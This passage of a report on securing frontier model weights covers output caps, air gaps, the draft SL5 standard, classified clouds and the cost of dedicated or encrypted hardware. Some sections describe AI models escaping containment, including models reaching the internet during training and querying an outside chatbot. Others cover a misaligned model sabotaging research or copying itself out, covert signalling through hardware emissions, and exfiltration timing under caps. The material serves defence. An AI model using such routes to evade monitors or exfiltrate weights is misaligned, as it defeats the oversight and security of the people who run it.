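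A guard can confirm that a checkpoint sent between sites has the right number of arrays with the right dimensions, but almost any set of numbers would pass that check. Filtering also doesn't address the main risk, because the whole file is secret and the developer wants it to leave. Encrypting the file and verifying the recipient's identity protect it better. A digital signature lets the receiving site confirm that nobody altered the checkpoint in transit, but it doesn't show that nobody sabotaged the training.

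### A cap on outgoing data

The draft SL5 standard keeps covered models in weight enclaves, which are isolated parts of a network that has no outside connection. Hardware at each enclave's boundary limits how fast data can leave. This cap counts only the amount of data, so it does not have to distinguish weights from answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the example that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever the method. The cap applies only to data that passes through the boundary hardware, so it does not stop someone from carrying out a drive.

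The time needed to send a model out under the cap is its size in bits divided by the capped rate. A one-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits.

| Cap on outgoing data | Tokens per second it allows, at 17 bits each | Time to send 1 terabyte | Time if the thief shrinks the file to a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 kilobits per second | 10,000 | 18 months | 4.5 months |
| 1 megabit per second | 59,000 | 93 days | 23 days |
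| 85 megabits per second | 5 million | 26 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 59 million | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes |

According to *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026), weights can be compressed, so a developer has to leave a margin when setting the cap on outgoing data. The table includes the last column for this reason.

A popular service cannot use the lower caps. If it sends 5 million tokens a second at 17 bits each, it needs 85 megabits per second for its answers alone, which adds up to more than nine-tenths of the model's size each day. A thief who took over the whole connection could remove the weights in 26 hours, but customers would stop receiving answers and the developer would surely notice. Using only 1% of the connection would take about 109 days and might go unnoticed.

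Even this much delay is useful. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early proposal for such caps, compares a model's size with the total data its servers must send. It argues that even if the servers must send too much data for an absolute limit to be practical, a thief would still have to control a substantial part of the outgoing connection.

If the service is spread over a hundred sites, each needs only 850 kilobits per second on average, and sending a complete copy from one site at that rate would take about 109 days. A thief who controlled all hundred could take a different hundredth of the file from each and again finish in 26 hours. Caps at each site therefore work best against an attacker who has broken into only a few. The real caps must be higher than the average because sites need spare capacity for busy hours.

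The developer can lower the cap on outgoing data by compressing the model's answers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that ordinary text compresses very well and weights generally compress less, so compression helps the defender more than the thief. If answers shrank to a quarter of their size, the mass service would need about 21 megabits per second, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take more than four days.

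The paper also outlines a layered system in which the strongest model only answers questions from a weaker gateway model, using a limited number of bits, and the gateway writes the full text for users. If ten bits were enough per reply, a service giving 10,000 replies a second would need only 100 kilobits per second, and sending a terabyte at that rate would take two and a half years. But ten bits can convey only a small part of what a strong model could contribute to a long answer.

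*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends combining caps on outgoing data with enforced formats and a rule that every message leaving the server must match an incoming request. A program planted on the server could then send data only when somebody outside asked for it. Verifying customers' identities would also give the developer a better chance of finding that person.

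### Internal use, training and small secrets

A cap suits a model that works mainly inside the developer's own company, because the developer can decide how much data has to leave. The draft was written mainly for a developer close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, summarising results before they leave, and releasing only high-level experiment plans for less capable models to carry out. If the model produced 50,000 tokens a second and four-fifths were reasoning that could stay inside, the remaining 10,000 a second would fit under the lowest cap in the table.

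Training inside one enclave also works well with a cap, since the weights and checkpoints stay there and little else has to leave. Training across several sites works less well, because each weight enclave must be in a single building and may not have a direct network connection to another, and transfers too large for the cap have to travel on encrypted drives. One speculative option in the draft is for sites to train by reinforcement learning and exchange their updates by drive once a day. A terabyte a day is equivalent to a continuous connection of 93 megabits per second, but the sites would have to wait for each delivery. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question, because the rule could make such training impractical.

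The cap also works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-gigabyte model could be sent out in about 22 hours. The draft calls for other controls where the size difference is too small. It does not yet specify any values for the cap.

A cap on outgoing data barely delays the theft of small secrets. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte description of a training method would take less than a tenth of a second to send. RAND notes that research ideas can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations or a visible screen. The cap also does not prevent sabotage, because it does not restrict incoming data.

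### Where the cap goes on a shared cluster

On rented hardware, a cap on outgoing data protects the weights only if it covers every route out of the machines that hold them. This is difficult when another tenant has GPUs in the same server, because a thief who broke through the isolation between the tenants could send the weights over the other tenant's connection. The operator could cap the whole server, but the other tenant may need to upload terabytes of its own data and is unlikely to accept a limit of 1 megabit per second.

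Whole servers avoid that conflict, but they still connect to shared storage and to the operator's management network. Capping the internet connection doesn't help if an intruder can copy the weights to storage that has a faster route out. The developer needs a group of machines with its own storage and a boundary that also covers management traffic. This is much easier to arrange for a training cluster reserved for months than for serving capacity that moves between customers every day.

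The cluster's operator could also defeat the cap. If the cap is a software setting on the operator's switches, an administrator can raise it, and so can anyone who steals the administrator's password. A separate hardware device with a fixed limit prevents this, but a technician may still be able to bypass it with a cable. The cap therefore protects against the operator only to the extent that the developer controls the device and the room it is in.

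### What developers have disclosed

In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic reported that it had introduced "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Security systems can block unusual outgoing traffic. Anthropic called these limits experimental and said that many of its other controls followed established practice. It expected the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to remove the weights unnoticed, even after compromising much of the company's network. It also said that weights might eventually have to move to networks with no outside connection.

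In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that limits on outgoing data made theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, which is a weaker claim than preventing it. The company's August report lists the limits among ten security controls. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's summary, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Neither of Anthropic's reports gives the maximum transfer rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

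In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, as part of security work that began in April. Blocking by default complements a cap on outgoing data by closing the routes nobody needs, which leaves the developer fewer to limit and watch.

OpenAI has mostly described restrictions on which programs may connect to the internet. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company was also strengthening its network controls so that an intruder in one workload would not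 automatically gain wider network access. These measures reduce the number of routes by which data can leave, but they do not cap the volume of data sent.

Anthropic's published protections are meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and similar attackers, but not insiders with access to the weights or states that specifically target the company. Its models also run on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's hardware, because customers can use Claude through their clouds. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security controls. The examples it gave in 2025 include separation between systems, audit logs and approval for access, but not limits on outgoing data.

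## Air gaps and dedicated enclaves

An air gap removes every link, wired or wireless, between the protected system and outside networks, whereas a cap on outgoing data only slows theft over such a link. Air gaps suit training better than serving, because a model that answers the public has to be reachable from the internet. They also rule out most sharing with other customers, whose work usually needs a connection.

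### What an air gap removes and what still crosses it

An air-gapped cluster has no outside connection, so an attacker abroad cannot log in with a stolen password, exploit a server flaw remotely or send the weights out over the internet. The SemiAnalysis testers worked through ordinary remote accounts, which such a cluster would not offer.

An air gap has to isolate everything connected to the machines that hold the weights. If a covered model shares a switch or a storage system with a tenant whose servers can reach the internet, there is no air gap, however carefully the operator sets permissions. A developer who wants an air gap on rented hardware therefore needs separate servers, storage, switches and management systems, and can share little with other customers except the building, its power and its cooling.

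The cluster still needs supplies and has to produce something useful, so five kinds of traffic continue to cross the gap.

| What crosses | Main risk | During training | During serving inside the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Hostile code gets in | Researchers change their code often | Updates are fewer and easier to test first |
| Data | Poisoned data or hostile prompts get in | Large deliveries, which can wait for checks | A constant stream of prompts |
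| Repairs | Tampered parts get in, or parts holding data get out | A failed machine can hold up the whole run | Staff can take one copy of the model offline |
| Staff | An insider steals or alters the weights | Researchers want direct access to the weights | Few people need direct access |
| Results | Someone hides weights among them | Progress reports and, at the end, the finished model | Every answer |

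Repairs alone bring many people and parts in and out of an enclave. If one in a hundred accelerators failed each month in a cluster of 100,000, technicians would have to replace about 33 a day. Each replacement involves a technician, a new part and an old part that the developer must wipe or destroy.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known breach of an air gap is Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. The control systems there had no internet connection, and nobody has officially confirmed how Stuxnet first got in. The usual explanation is that a contractor or a recruited insider carried it in on a removable drive. Stuxnet was built for sabotage, so it only had to get in, whereas a thief must also get the stolen data out.

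Removable drives recur in later accounts. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary, disclosed that an infected flash drive had let a foreign intelligence agency's program into American military networks, including classified ones, in 2008. The security company ESET reviewed 17 sets of malware built for air-gapped networks in *Jumping the Air Gap* (2021). All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap. ESET found no real attack that used sound or radio signals instead, although researchers have demonstrated such methods in laboratories.

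Staff can also take data out of an isolated network, and they may not need malicious software to do it. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, had authorised access to the military's Secret network and copied hundreds of thousands of documents that WikiLeaks began to publish in 2010.

These cases are a biased sample, since they include only breaches that were discovered and made public, but they suggest which weaknesses to check first. Nevo lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the attacks a developer should expect, alongside bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. For model weights, these past breaches are less reassuring than the slow speed of covert channels, because the whole file fits on one portable drive. A developer behind an air gap therefore has to control drives and the people who carry them at least as strictly as it would otherwise control its network.

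### How governments run classified clouds

Governments also rent cloud services for secret work, and some of their rules on sharing hardware are public. In the United States, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets requirements for companies that sell cloud services to the military. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sorts information into four Impact Levels and restricts who may share the hardware at each level.

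| Impact Level | Information | Customers who may share the infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or of low sensitivity | Anyone, including the general public |
| 4 | Sensitive but unclassified | Governments and their contractors, and sometimes other companies |
| 5 | More sensitive, including unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and their contractors |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | Federal agencies and contractors doing Secret work, in facilities approved for it |

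At Impact Level 6, the provider must dedicate the entire infrastructure to this work and keep it separate from the rest of its cloud. This requirement also covers the systems that manage the servers, which have often been the weak point in commercial clouds. Users connect through private links to SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret information, or through other approved circuits. The guide does not cover Top Secret work, which falls under separate policies.

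DISA requires the Secret cloud to be physically separate from local governments, companies and the public, but accepts "virtual/logical separation" between federal agencies and between their individual projects. Two agencies may therefore run virtual machines on the same server. This resembles the system-high practice of the older military computers.

The guide explains why outsiders have to stay off the hardware. An attacker might exploit a flaw in the virtualisation software or the management systems, and the provider's privileged staff might reach customers' data. If police seize one customer's data, they may also take military data stored on the same disks.

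DISA based these rules on its judgement of the risk and does not support them with test results, but it has access to secret evidence about state attacks. It relies on virtual machines to separate cleared agencies from each other, but not to separate Secret information from ordinary customers. A developer who considers a covered model as sensitive as a military secret would have to reach the same conclusion and keep outside tenants off the machines that hold it.

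AI developers could in theory also share a closed cloud among themselves, as the federal agencies do. The agencies can do this because they answer to one government, which vets all their staff and can prosecute leakers. Competing developers have no such common authority, and each would have a strong interest in the others' weights.

#### Buildings, staff and software

A classified cloud can be housed in a commercial data centre instead of its own building on a military base. Military equipment there can count as "virtually on-premises" if it meets conditions set by DISA. It must stand in a separate cage or room, or at least in locked cabinets, with electronic entry control, cameras and intrusion alarms. The equipment and its management systems must serve only the defence customer. Developers who rent space in a commercial data centre could use a similar arrangement, but they would still depend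 on the owner for power and cooling.

The rules for staff became stricter in 2026. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an article by InfusionPoints, a company that advises cloud providers, describes a new version of the guide dated 30 June. At Impact Level 4 and above, everyone at the provider with access to the information systems now counts as an administrator and needs a government background investigation. Impact Level 6 also requires US citizenship and eligibility for classified access. People without an account, such as cleaners, may enter under escort, but an escort does not replace the investigation for anyone who logs in. InfusionPoints complains that providers cannot control how long the investigations take.

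Classified clouds use mostly ordinary technology. DISA expects an Impact Level 6 service to be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial one, and Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret as built on the same principles and architecture as its public cloud. Cleared US citizens operate Azure Government Secret, which has three regions more than 500 miles apart. AWS also has a Secret Region approved at Impact Level 6. Because the designs are similar, a flaw in the commercial software may also exist in the classified copy. Far fewer people can reach it there, which is the main security benefit of separate hardware.

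SIPRNet is separated from the public internet but not from all other networks. It has many users at many sites, and Manning was one of them. Connecting the machines that hold model weights to a large Secret network would be a poor substitute for real isolation unless very few of the network's users could reach those machines.

### Frontier models on classified systems

Developers have already placed models in such environments. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud without internet access for US intelligence agencies. The model could read users' files but did not learn from them, so its weights did not absorb the agencies' secrets and become classified as a result.

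OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plan was to run Venado on a classified network and share it among researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories.

In both cases, the hardware was shared only within government. Several laboratories were to use Venado, and the intelligence cloud served more than one agency. The public accounts do not show whether two agencies' jobs ever ran on the same accelerator at the same time.

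Both are examples of serving. The developers had trained these models on their usual clusters and then delivered finished copies. A classified site may guard its copy very well, but a thief can still go after the copies that serve the public. Such a deployment mainly protects the agencies' questions and documents. To protect the weights of a covered model, the developer would have to keep every copy at a site like this, starting with the first checkpoint.

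### The architecture in the draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard describes what that would involve. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, published version 0.1 in March 2026. About 100 specialists work on its technical side, including security engineers from AI developers and data centre companies. The group wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to that level within six months of deciding they need it. Thiergart and colleagues therefore began with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips.

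The draft assumes attackers at the top of RAND's scale. It is meant to prevent theft, tampering and loss of service, and it protects the covered models, the data that goes into them, their outputs, and the research and software that would help someone build similar models. Thiergart and colleagues also treat a misaligned model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as a kind of insider, but this version contains no measures specific to that threat.

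#### Two layers of network

The outer layer is an air-gapped network for developing, training and using models inside the company. It has no connection to outside networks, but it may include several sites and remote offices. The sites are joined by encrypted links, each of which passes through two encryption devices in a row. The devices come from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic.

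The inner layer consists of the weight enclaves. Each is in a single building and has its own cap on outgoing data. Training, fine-tuning, answering requests and studying a model's internals take place there because these jobs read the weights directly.

Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave. Staff therefore cannot open interactive coding sessions there, although much AI research is done that way. To keep research moving, the draft lets less thoroughly reviewed code run in the outer network, in confined environments without direct access to the weights. A covered model in an enclave could propose an experiment, have it run outside, and receive the result.

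The network has no publicly accessible components, so a model covered by this standard could serve the developer's own staff but not the public. To sell access, the developer would have to move a copy out of the enclave, and that copy would lose the strict protection. The draft therefore offers a way to train a dangerous model safely and use it in-house, but like RAND's SL5, it does not solve public serving.

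#### Rooms and people

The rooms follow US government specifications for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows except those required by safety codes. All equipment is wired, and nobody may bring in wireless devices. Each entrance has two interlocking doors, so an intruder cannot follow an employee inside.

Shielding keeps radio signals in, and filtered power stops anyone from inferring activity from the electricity supply. The racks that process covered models need their own shielding, which must weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, a factor of 10 billion in power. Horvath and colleagues have picked up faint traces of a model's weights from a metre away, and an attacker at SL5 may be years ahead of public research, so this much shielding may be warranted even though ESET found that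 real attackers used drives. According to the draft, an advanced model might also be able to send messages by deliberately varying its hardware's emissions.

At least two authorised people must be present in these rooms at all times. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearance levels needs a continuous escort, including repair staff from outside suppliers. Two people, one of them with that top clearance, must approve sensitive operations on the weights. Network isolation does not stop a bribed technician, but these rules would prevent one from working alone. They are hard to apply in an ordinary shared data centre, where the operator's staff look after many customers' machines.

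### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues list their doubts openly, and several of them affect whether a private company could run such a site at all.

The developer's own chief security officer or site manager would certify that the rooms meet the specifications. The draft leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is good reason to doubt that it does, because the company would decide which of its models are covered, build the rooms to protect them and then approve its own work, all while competitors were trying to move faster. An outside inspector would at least remove the conflict of interest in that final approval.

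Vetting has a similar weakness. Staff would fill in a private version of the form that US officials complete for a security clearance, and the developer would repeat the checks every 13 to 18 months, depending on the clearance level. But a company can use only sources it can legally access. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor employees, and the draft has no settled method for screening people from other countries. Companies may need a classified contract or new legislation to get enough help from the government. Even then, they would face delays, judging by InfusionPoints' complaint about the military clouds.

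The most important gap for shared data centres is in an appendix, where Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how to isolate the power, cooling and fire suppression that protected areas share. An enclave could share a building with other customers if a locked and shielded rack were enough, but even a separate rented room would be inadequate if the enclave needs a whole building.

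#### Training over several sites

Keeping each enclave in one building restricts serving very little. A courier can bring an encrypted copy of the finished model to another enclave, where it may stay in use for months. Each building needs only one delivery per model, so a developer could supply ten buildings with ten deliveries.

Training depends on constant communication between accelerators, so the same rule may prevent a run from spanning several buildings. If the accelerators combine their results every ten seconds, they do so 8,640 times a day, whereas sites relying on one daily delivery of drives could do so only once. The draft's speculative option of daily exchanges would therefore work only for training methods that tolerate day-long gaps.

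The alternative is a fast network link between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against the strongest states, and they ask outside experts for evidence. Until somebody provides it, a developer who follows the draft has to fit the whole run into one building, so the power and space available there limit the size of the run.

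Carried drives also have the worst security record of any way to move data across an air gap. Encryption protects the data on a stolen drive as long as the key travels separately, but it does not make the contents safe to load. The receiving enclave should accept only files in a fixed format, signed by the sending site, and should never run programs from the drive. Model updates suit these restrictions better than most data because they are arrays of numbers of a known size. A saboteur who controls the sending site could still alter the numbers.

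Nevo suggests building up to training in stages. The US government would first pay for small pilot sites that can serve models but not train large ones from scratch. These sites would test the protections and could take in a model whose danger became clear only after training. Full-scale sites would follow, owned by the government and run together with companies, much like the national laboratories. Starting with serving makes technical sense because serving needs far less hardware in one place than training does, but this approach leaves the original training cluster, and any copies of the weights still on it, outside the new protections.

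### OpenAI's training without live internet access

No developer has announced a site that meets the SL5 draft. OpenAI took a smaller step in the autumn of 2026, mainly to contain its own models. That July, its models had reached the internet from a restricted research environment through a shared software service. OpenAI said in August that it had since removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced the number of accounts with permanent special privileges.

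*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported on 23 October that OpenAI's frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. They now use a stored copy of the web, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). This replaces a live two-way connection with data that staff can check in advance. However, the copy goes out of date, and a model cannot use it to practise tasks that need a real website to respond.

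OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explained on 18 November how the company isolates models under development. A Japanese news report summarising it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three layers of isolation. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computers, and a boundary around the whole cluster blocks the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find weaknesses first. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, the monitor alerts the security team and automatically stops the job.

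A central system can also halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so each researcher's program does not need its own off switch. The output also stops if the central system fails.

The incident that preceded this account shows why speed matters. On 20 September a research model gained limited access to the internet during training and sent a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. That would be long enough to send the terabyte of weights over an unrestricted connection of 1 gigabit per second. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

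These measures fall short of an air gap. The network can still physically carry the connections that the cluster's boundary blocks, so a wrong setting can reopen one, as the September incident showed. The measures also address escape by a model more than intrusion by a state. Halting the model's output does not stop a human intruder's program from copying files, and isolating the cluster from the internet does not control who else uses the hardware.

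OpenAI's approach differs most from the SL5 draft after training. OpenAI moves a model out of isolation when employees start to use it for their daily work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code, and OpenAI relies mainly on the model's own training, automatic filters and monitoring. The SL5 draft keeps this internal use behind the air gap because it expects states to want a model that does a company's research more than any other.

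## What dedicated hardware costs and who uses it

Stronger isolation leaves fewer customers to share the cost of a cluster. Keeping other tenants off the machines adds little to the cost of training, because a large run fills its servers anyway, but it can add a lot to the cost of serving. In recent tests, encrypting the work so that the cloud operator can't read it reduced serving speed by between almost nothing and 39%, depending mostly on the software. The only public estimate of what sites that meet SL5 would cost is "tens of billions" of dollars.

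### Who rents from whom

The largest developers rent from many companies at once. Nanos and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that rent GPUs from neoclouds, though several of these developers run large clouds of their own.

Anthropic's contracts give an idea of the scale of spending. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a rush to sign SpaceX, Google and others after demand for Anthropic's coding and office tools surprised the company. SpaceX supplies its Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 data centres (Scott, 2026, *SpaceX Becomes A "Neo Cloud" Landlord*). In August 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay the London neocloud Nscale $45 billion over six years for capacity at a campus in West Virginia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). The same month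 it signed a six-year, $10 billion deal with Volta (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*).

Nanos and colleagues report that frontier developers rent bare-metal servers and generally give the neocloud only read-only access to their systems. That stops the operator's staff from changing the software through ordinary tools. It protects the weights only if the access is limited to data such as temperatures and error counts, because anyone who can read the weight files can copy them. The operator's technicians can also still open the servers. SemiAnalysis interviews both customers and providers, so it is well placed to know how these contracts work, but it does not say which developers require which terms.

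The published policies appear not to require dedicated hardware. A cloud partner might meet Anthropic's requirement for equivalent security controls without reserving whole servers, and the SL2 target that Nevo found in Google DeepMind's 2025 framework would allow standard cloud data centres. If these policies still stand, developers use exclusive hardware out of commercial habit and could stop without breaking a public promise.

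A developer that rents only part of a site may not know who its neighbours are. Nanos and colleagues found tenants who were reselling their GPUs to their own customers. They also say that a growing number of neoclouds sell AI inference on the same infrastructure they rent out by the hour. A contract for exclusive servers should therefore also cover the network and storage, and forbid the operator from reselling unused hours.

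Some developers also place models on hardware in their customers' buildings. NVIDIA says that Dell and SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, use NVIDIA's confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect weights there. The customer doesn't have to share the machine with other companies, but the risk is then that the customer, rather than a cloud operator, might copy the model.

### What idle machines cost

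The cost of a service's quiet hours depends on utilisation, the share of the time that the machines are busy:

hardware needed = average work ÷ utilisation

Suppose a service has enough work, on average, to keep 6,000 accelerators fully busy. If it keeps its own machines 60% busy, it needs 10,000 of them. A pool shared with other customers might reach 85%, because customers' busy hours differ, and the same work would then take about 7,060. The service therefore needs about 42% more accelerators if it uses dedicated hardware. Both utilization percentages are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to the 60% figure.

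| Utilisation of the developer's own machines | Extra hardware compared with a shared pool at 85% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 42% |
| 70% | 21% |
| 80% | 6% |

A developer can raise utilisation without admitting outside tenants by giving idle machines work that can wait. Filling half the idle time of the first service would raise its utilisation to 80%. Research experiments are convenient for this, but they run new, lightly reviewed code, which the draft SL5 standard keeps away from the weights. Having the covered model work through a queue of long, non-urgent tasks is safer.

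Dedicated hardware adds very little to the cost of a training run that keeps its machines busy. If the run uses them 95% of the time, dedicated hardware costs only about 2% more for the same work, even if a shared pool could reach 97%. Idle time between runs costs more, but developers can fill it with smaller experiments once they have removed the weights from the machines.

Renting whole servers also wastes capacity when a model does not fill them. A single copy of the terabyte model leaves six of the 16 GPUs in its two servers unused, so the developer pays for 60% more GPUs than it needs. The waste disappears at scale, since four copies fill five servers exactly. It also shrinks with newer chips. A B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so one eight-GPU server can hold the model and leave more than 400 gigabytes for users' requests.

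Frontier developers don't publish measured utilisation for their serving machines, so the real cost of dedicated hardware is unsettled. When Nanos and colleagues saw other tenants' data through a faulty monitoring system, they noted that many of the GPUs were idle, but gave no figure. Benchmarks report "GPU utilisation" only for periods when a chip has requests to answer. In one test, a B200 with 64 simultaneous requests was 74% busy, but the test didn't measure how many hours a real service would leave the chip without requests.

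### Slower serving under encryption

Confidential computing has two main running costs. The first arises whenever the main processor starts a piece of work on the GPU, because the instruction crosses an encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by the company Confidential.ai, measured 15.7 microseconds per start on a B200, compared with 3.45 without encryption. The delay for each round of tokens is therefore roughly:

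extra time = number of starts × 12 microseconds

With eight simultaneous requests, the serving program vLLM started about 185 pieces of work for each round of tokens from a 9-billion-weight Qwen model. This added 2.3 milliseconds to a round that normally took 4.5 milliseconds, cutting the speed by a third. The delay is fixed, so a larger batch of requests spreads it over more tokens. Software can also record a whole round in advance and submit it all at once, which reduced the extra time from 141% to 4% in a synthetic test.

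Another delay comes from copying each new token back to the main processor. Serving software normally does this while the GPU keeps computing, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait. With the standard version of SGLang, another serving program, an 8-billion-weight model lost 34–39% of its speed. Confidential.ai then modified SGLang so that a separate worker handles the copying. On the modified version, a 72-billion-weight model showed no measurable loss with up to 32 requests of a fixed size. Across other sizes, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. These changes were not yet standard in the released software, so a developer who only switches on confidential mode will probably see the larger slowdown.

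The second main source of overhead is encryption of the links between GPUs, which took 11–18% of their bandwidth and made small messages about four times as slow. Software cannot remove this overhead, but a developer can reduce the traffic between GPUs. MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, lost about 3% of its speed on eight GPUs and 1.5% on four, and the four GPUs still delivered 94% of the output of the eight. With 256-token answers, the loss on eight GPUs rose to 14%, because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt.

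Tests on the older H100 gave different results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found losses of 4–8% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on a machine rented from Microsoft's Azure. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found losses of 15% and 17% for two other models on a machine rented from Google. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token, and the larger model stopped gaining speed at 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 40 without encryption. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity. They did not measure where the time went, so differences in software, processors or workload could explain the gap between the two studies.

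*EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the relative overhead on an H200 falls as batches and prompts grow, as expected from a fixed delay.

NVIDIA claims up to 98% of the speed of an unprotected system, but its own results for a 397-billion-weight Qwen model on B300 GPUs reach 98% in only two of 14 settings. The losses range from 1.0% to 7.5% and average just under 4%. NVIDIA says it measured the wait for the first token, where Wang and colleagues found the largest penalty, but leaves it out of the table of results.

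| Test | Hardware | Model and load | Serving speed lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | One H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and input sizes | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | Qwen3-30B, 5 requests a second | 17% |
| Confidential.ai, standard software | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once | 34–39% |
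| Confidential.ai, modified software | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Confidential.ai, modified software | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 32 requests at once | About 3% |
| NVIDIA, modified software | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 4–256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% |

NVIDIA's claim is therefore close to right for a large model on current hardware with carefully tuned software, but it is a poor guide to what a customer gets by default. Yin and Wang's losses of 13–27% fall between the tuned and default cases.

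### Slower training under encryption

Early estimates for training were alarming. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, found that encryption made training on four GPUs 8.7 times as slow on average, and 41.6 times as slow for GPT-2-XL, an older language model. During each training step, the GPUs combine their results in several exchanges. With n GPUs and k exchanges, each GPU has to do this many rounds of encryption or decryption:

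4 × k × (n − 1)

GPT-2-XL needed 142 exchanges per step, which came to 1,704 rounds per step on four GPUs. Combining the results into fewer, larger exchanges reduced the slowdown to about threefold.

NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own software. Blackwell GPUs encrypt their links in hardware, and the slowdown is far smaller. On eight B200s, Confidential.ai found that each training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-weight model and 11% longer for a model of about 43 billion weights built from many specialised parts. At 13%, a 90-day run would take about 102 days. Training the first model with lower-precision numbers raised the slowdown to 24%. Tinfoil's loss of 18–32%, mentioned earlier, is worse.

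All these results come from at most eight GPUs, whereas a frontier run uses thousands. Between servers, confidential mode blocks the direct route from GPU memory to the network card, so data must pass through the main processors. *Confidential LLM Inference* cites a limit of 3 gigabytes per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 without protection. At those speeds, moving a terabyte takes five and a half minutes instead of 25 seconds. Confidential.ai did not measure training across servers. NVIDIA promises near-unencrypted speed for its 72-GPU Rubin rack, but its product page gives no test results. A developer therefore could not responsibly use the 13% figure to plan a frontier run.

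### Prices for dedicated and government capacity

The public contracts give total prices but not the premium for exclusivity. Anthropic's reported $45 billion deal with Nscale covers 460 megawatts (Kobie, 2026, *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*). The price works out at $7.5 billion a year, or about $16 million per megawatt per year. Nobody has said what Nscale would charge for the same capacity if it could rent the idle hours to others.

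For a service that would need $7.5 billion of shared capacity a year, the 42% increase in hardware described above would add about $3.1 billion. A 15% loss from encryption would add $1.3 billion and a 3% loss about $230 million, so tuning the software would save many times what it costs.

A small service whose dangerous model fits on one GPU would spend about $210,000 on GPUs it doesn't need if it bought an eight-GPU server, since *Confidential LLM Inference* puts the price of one H100 at about $30,000. Such a service might do without a GPU. At Google's prices for spare capacity, running the 7-billion-parameter Llama model on a GPU in confidential mode cost up to twice as much per token as running it on a protected CPU, though the CPU's cost advantage disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests.

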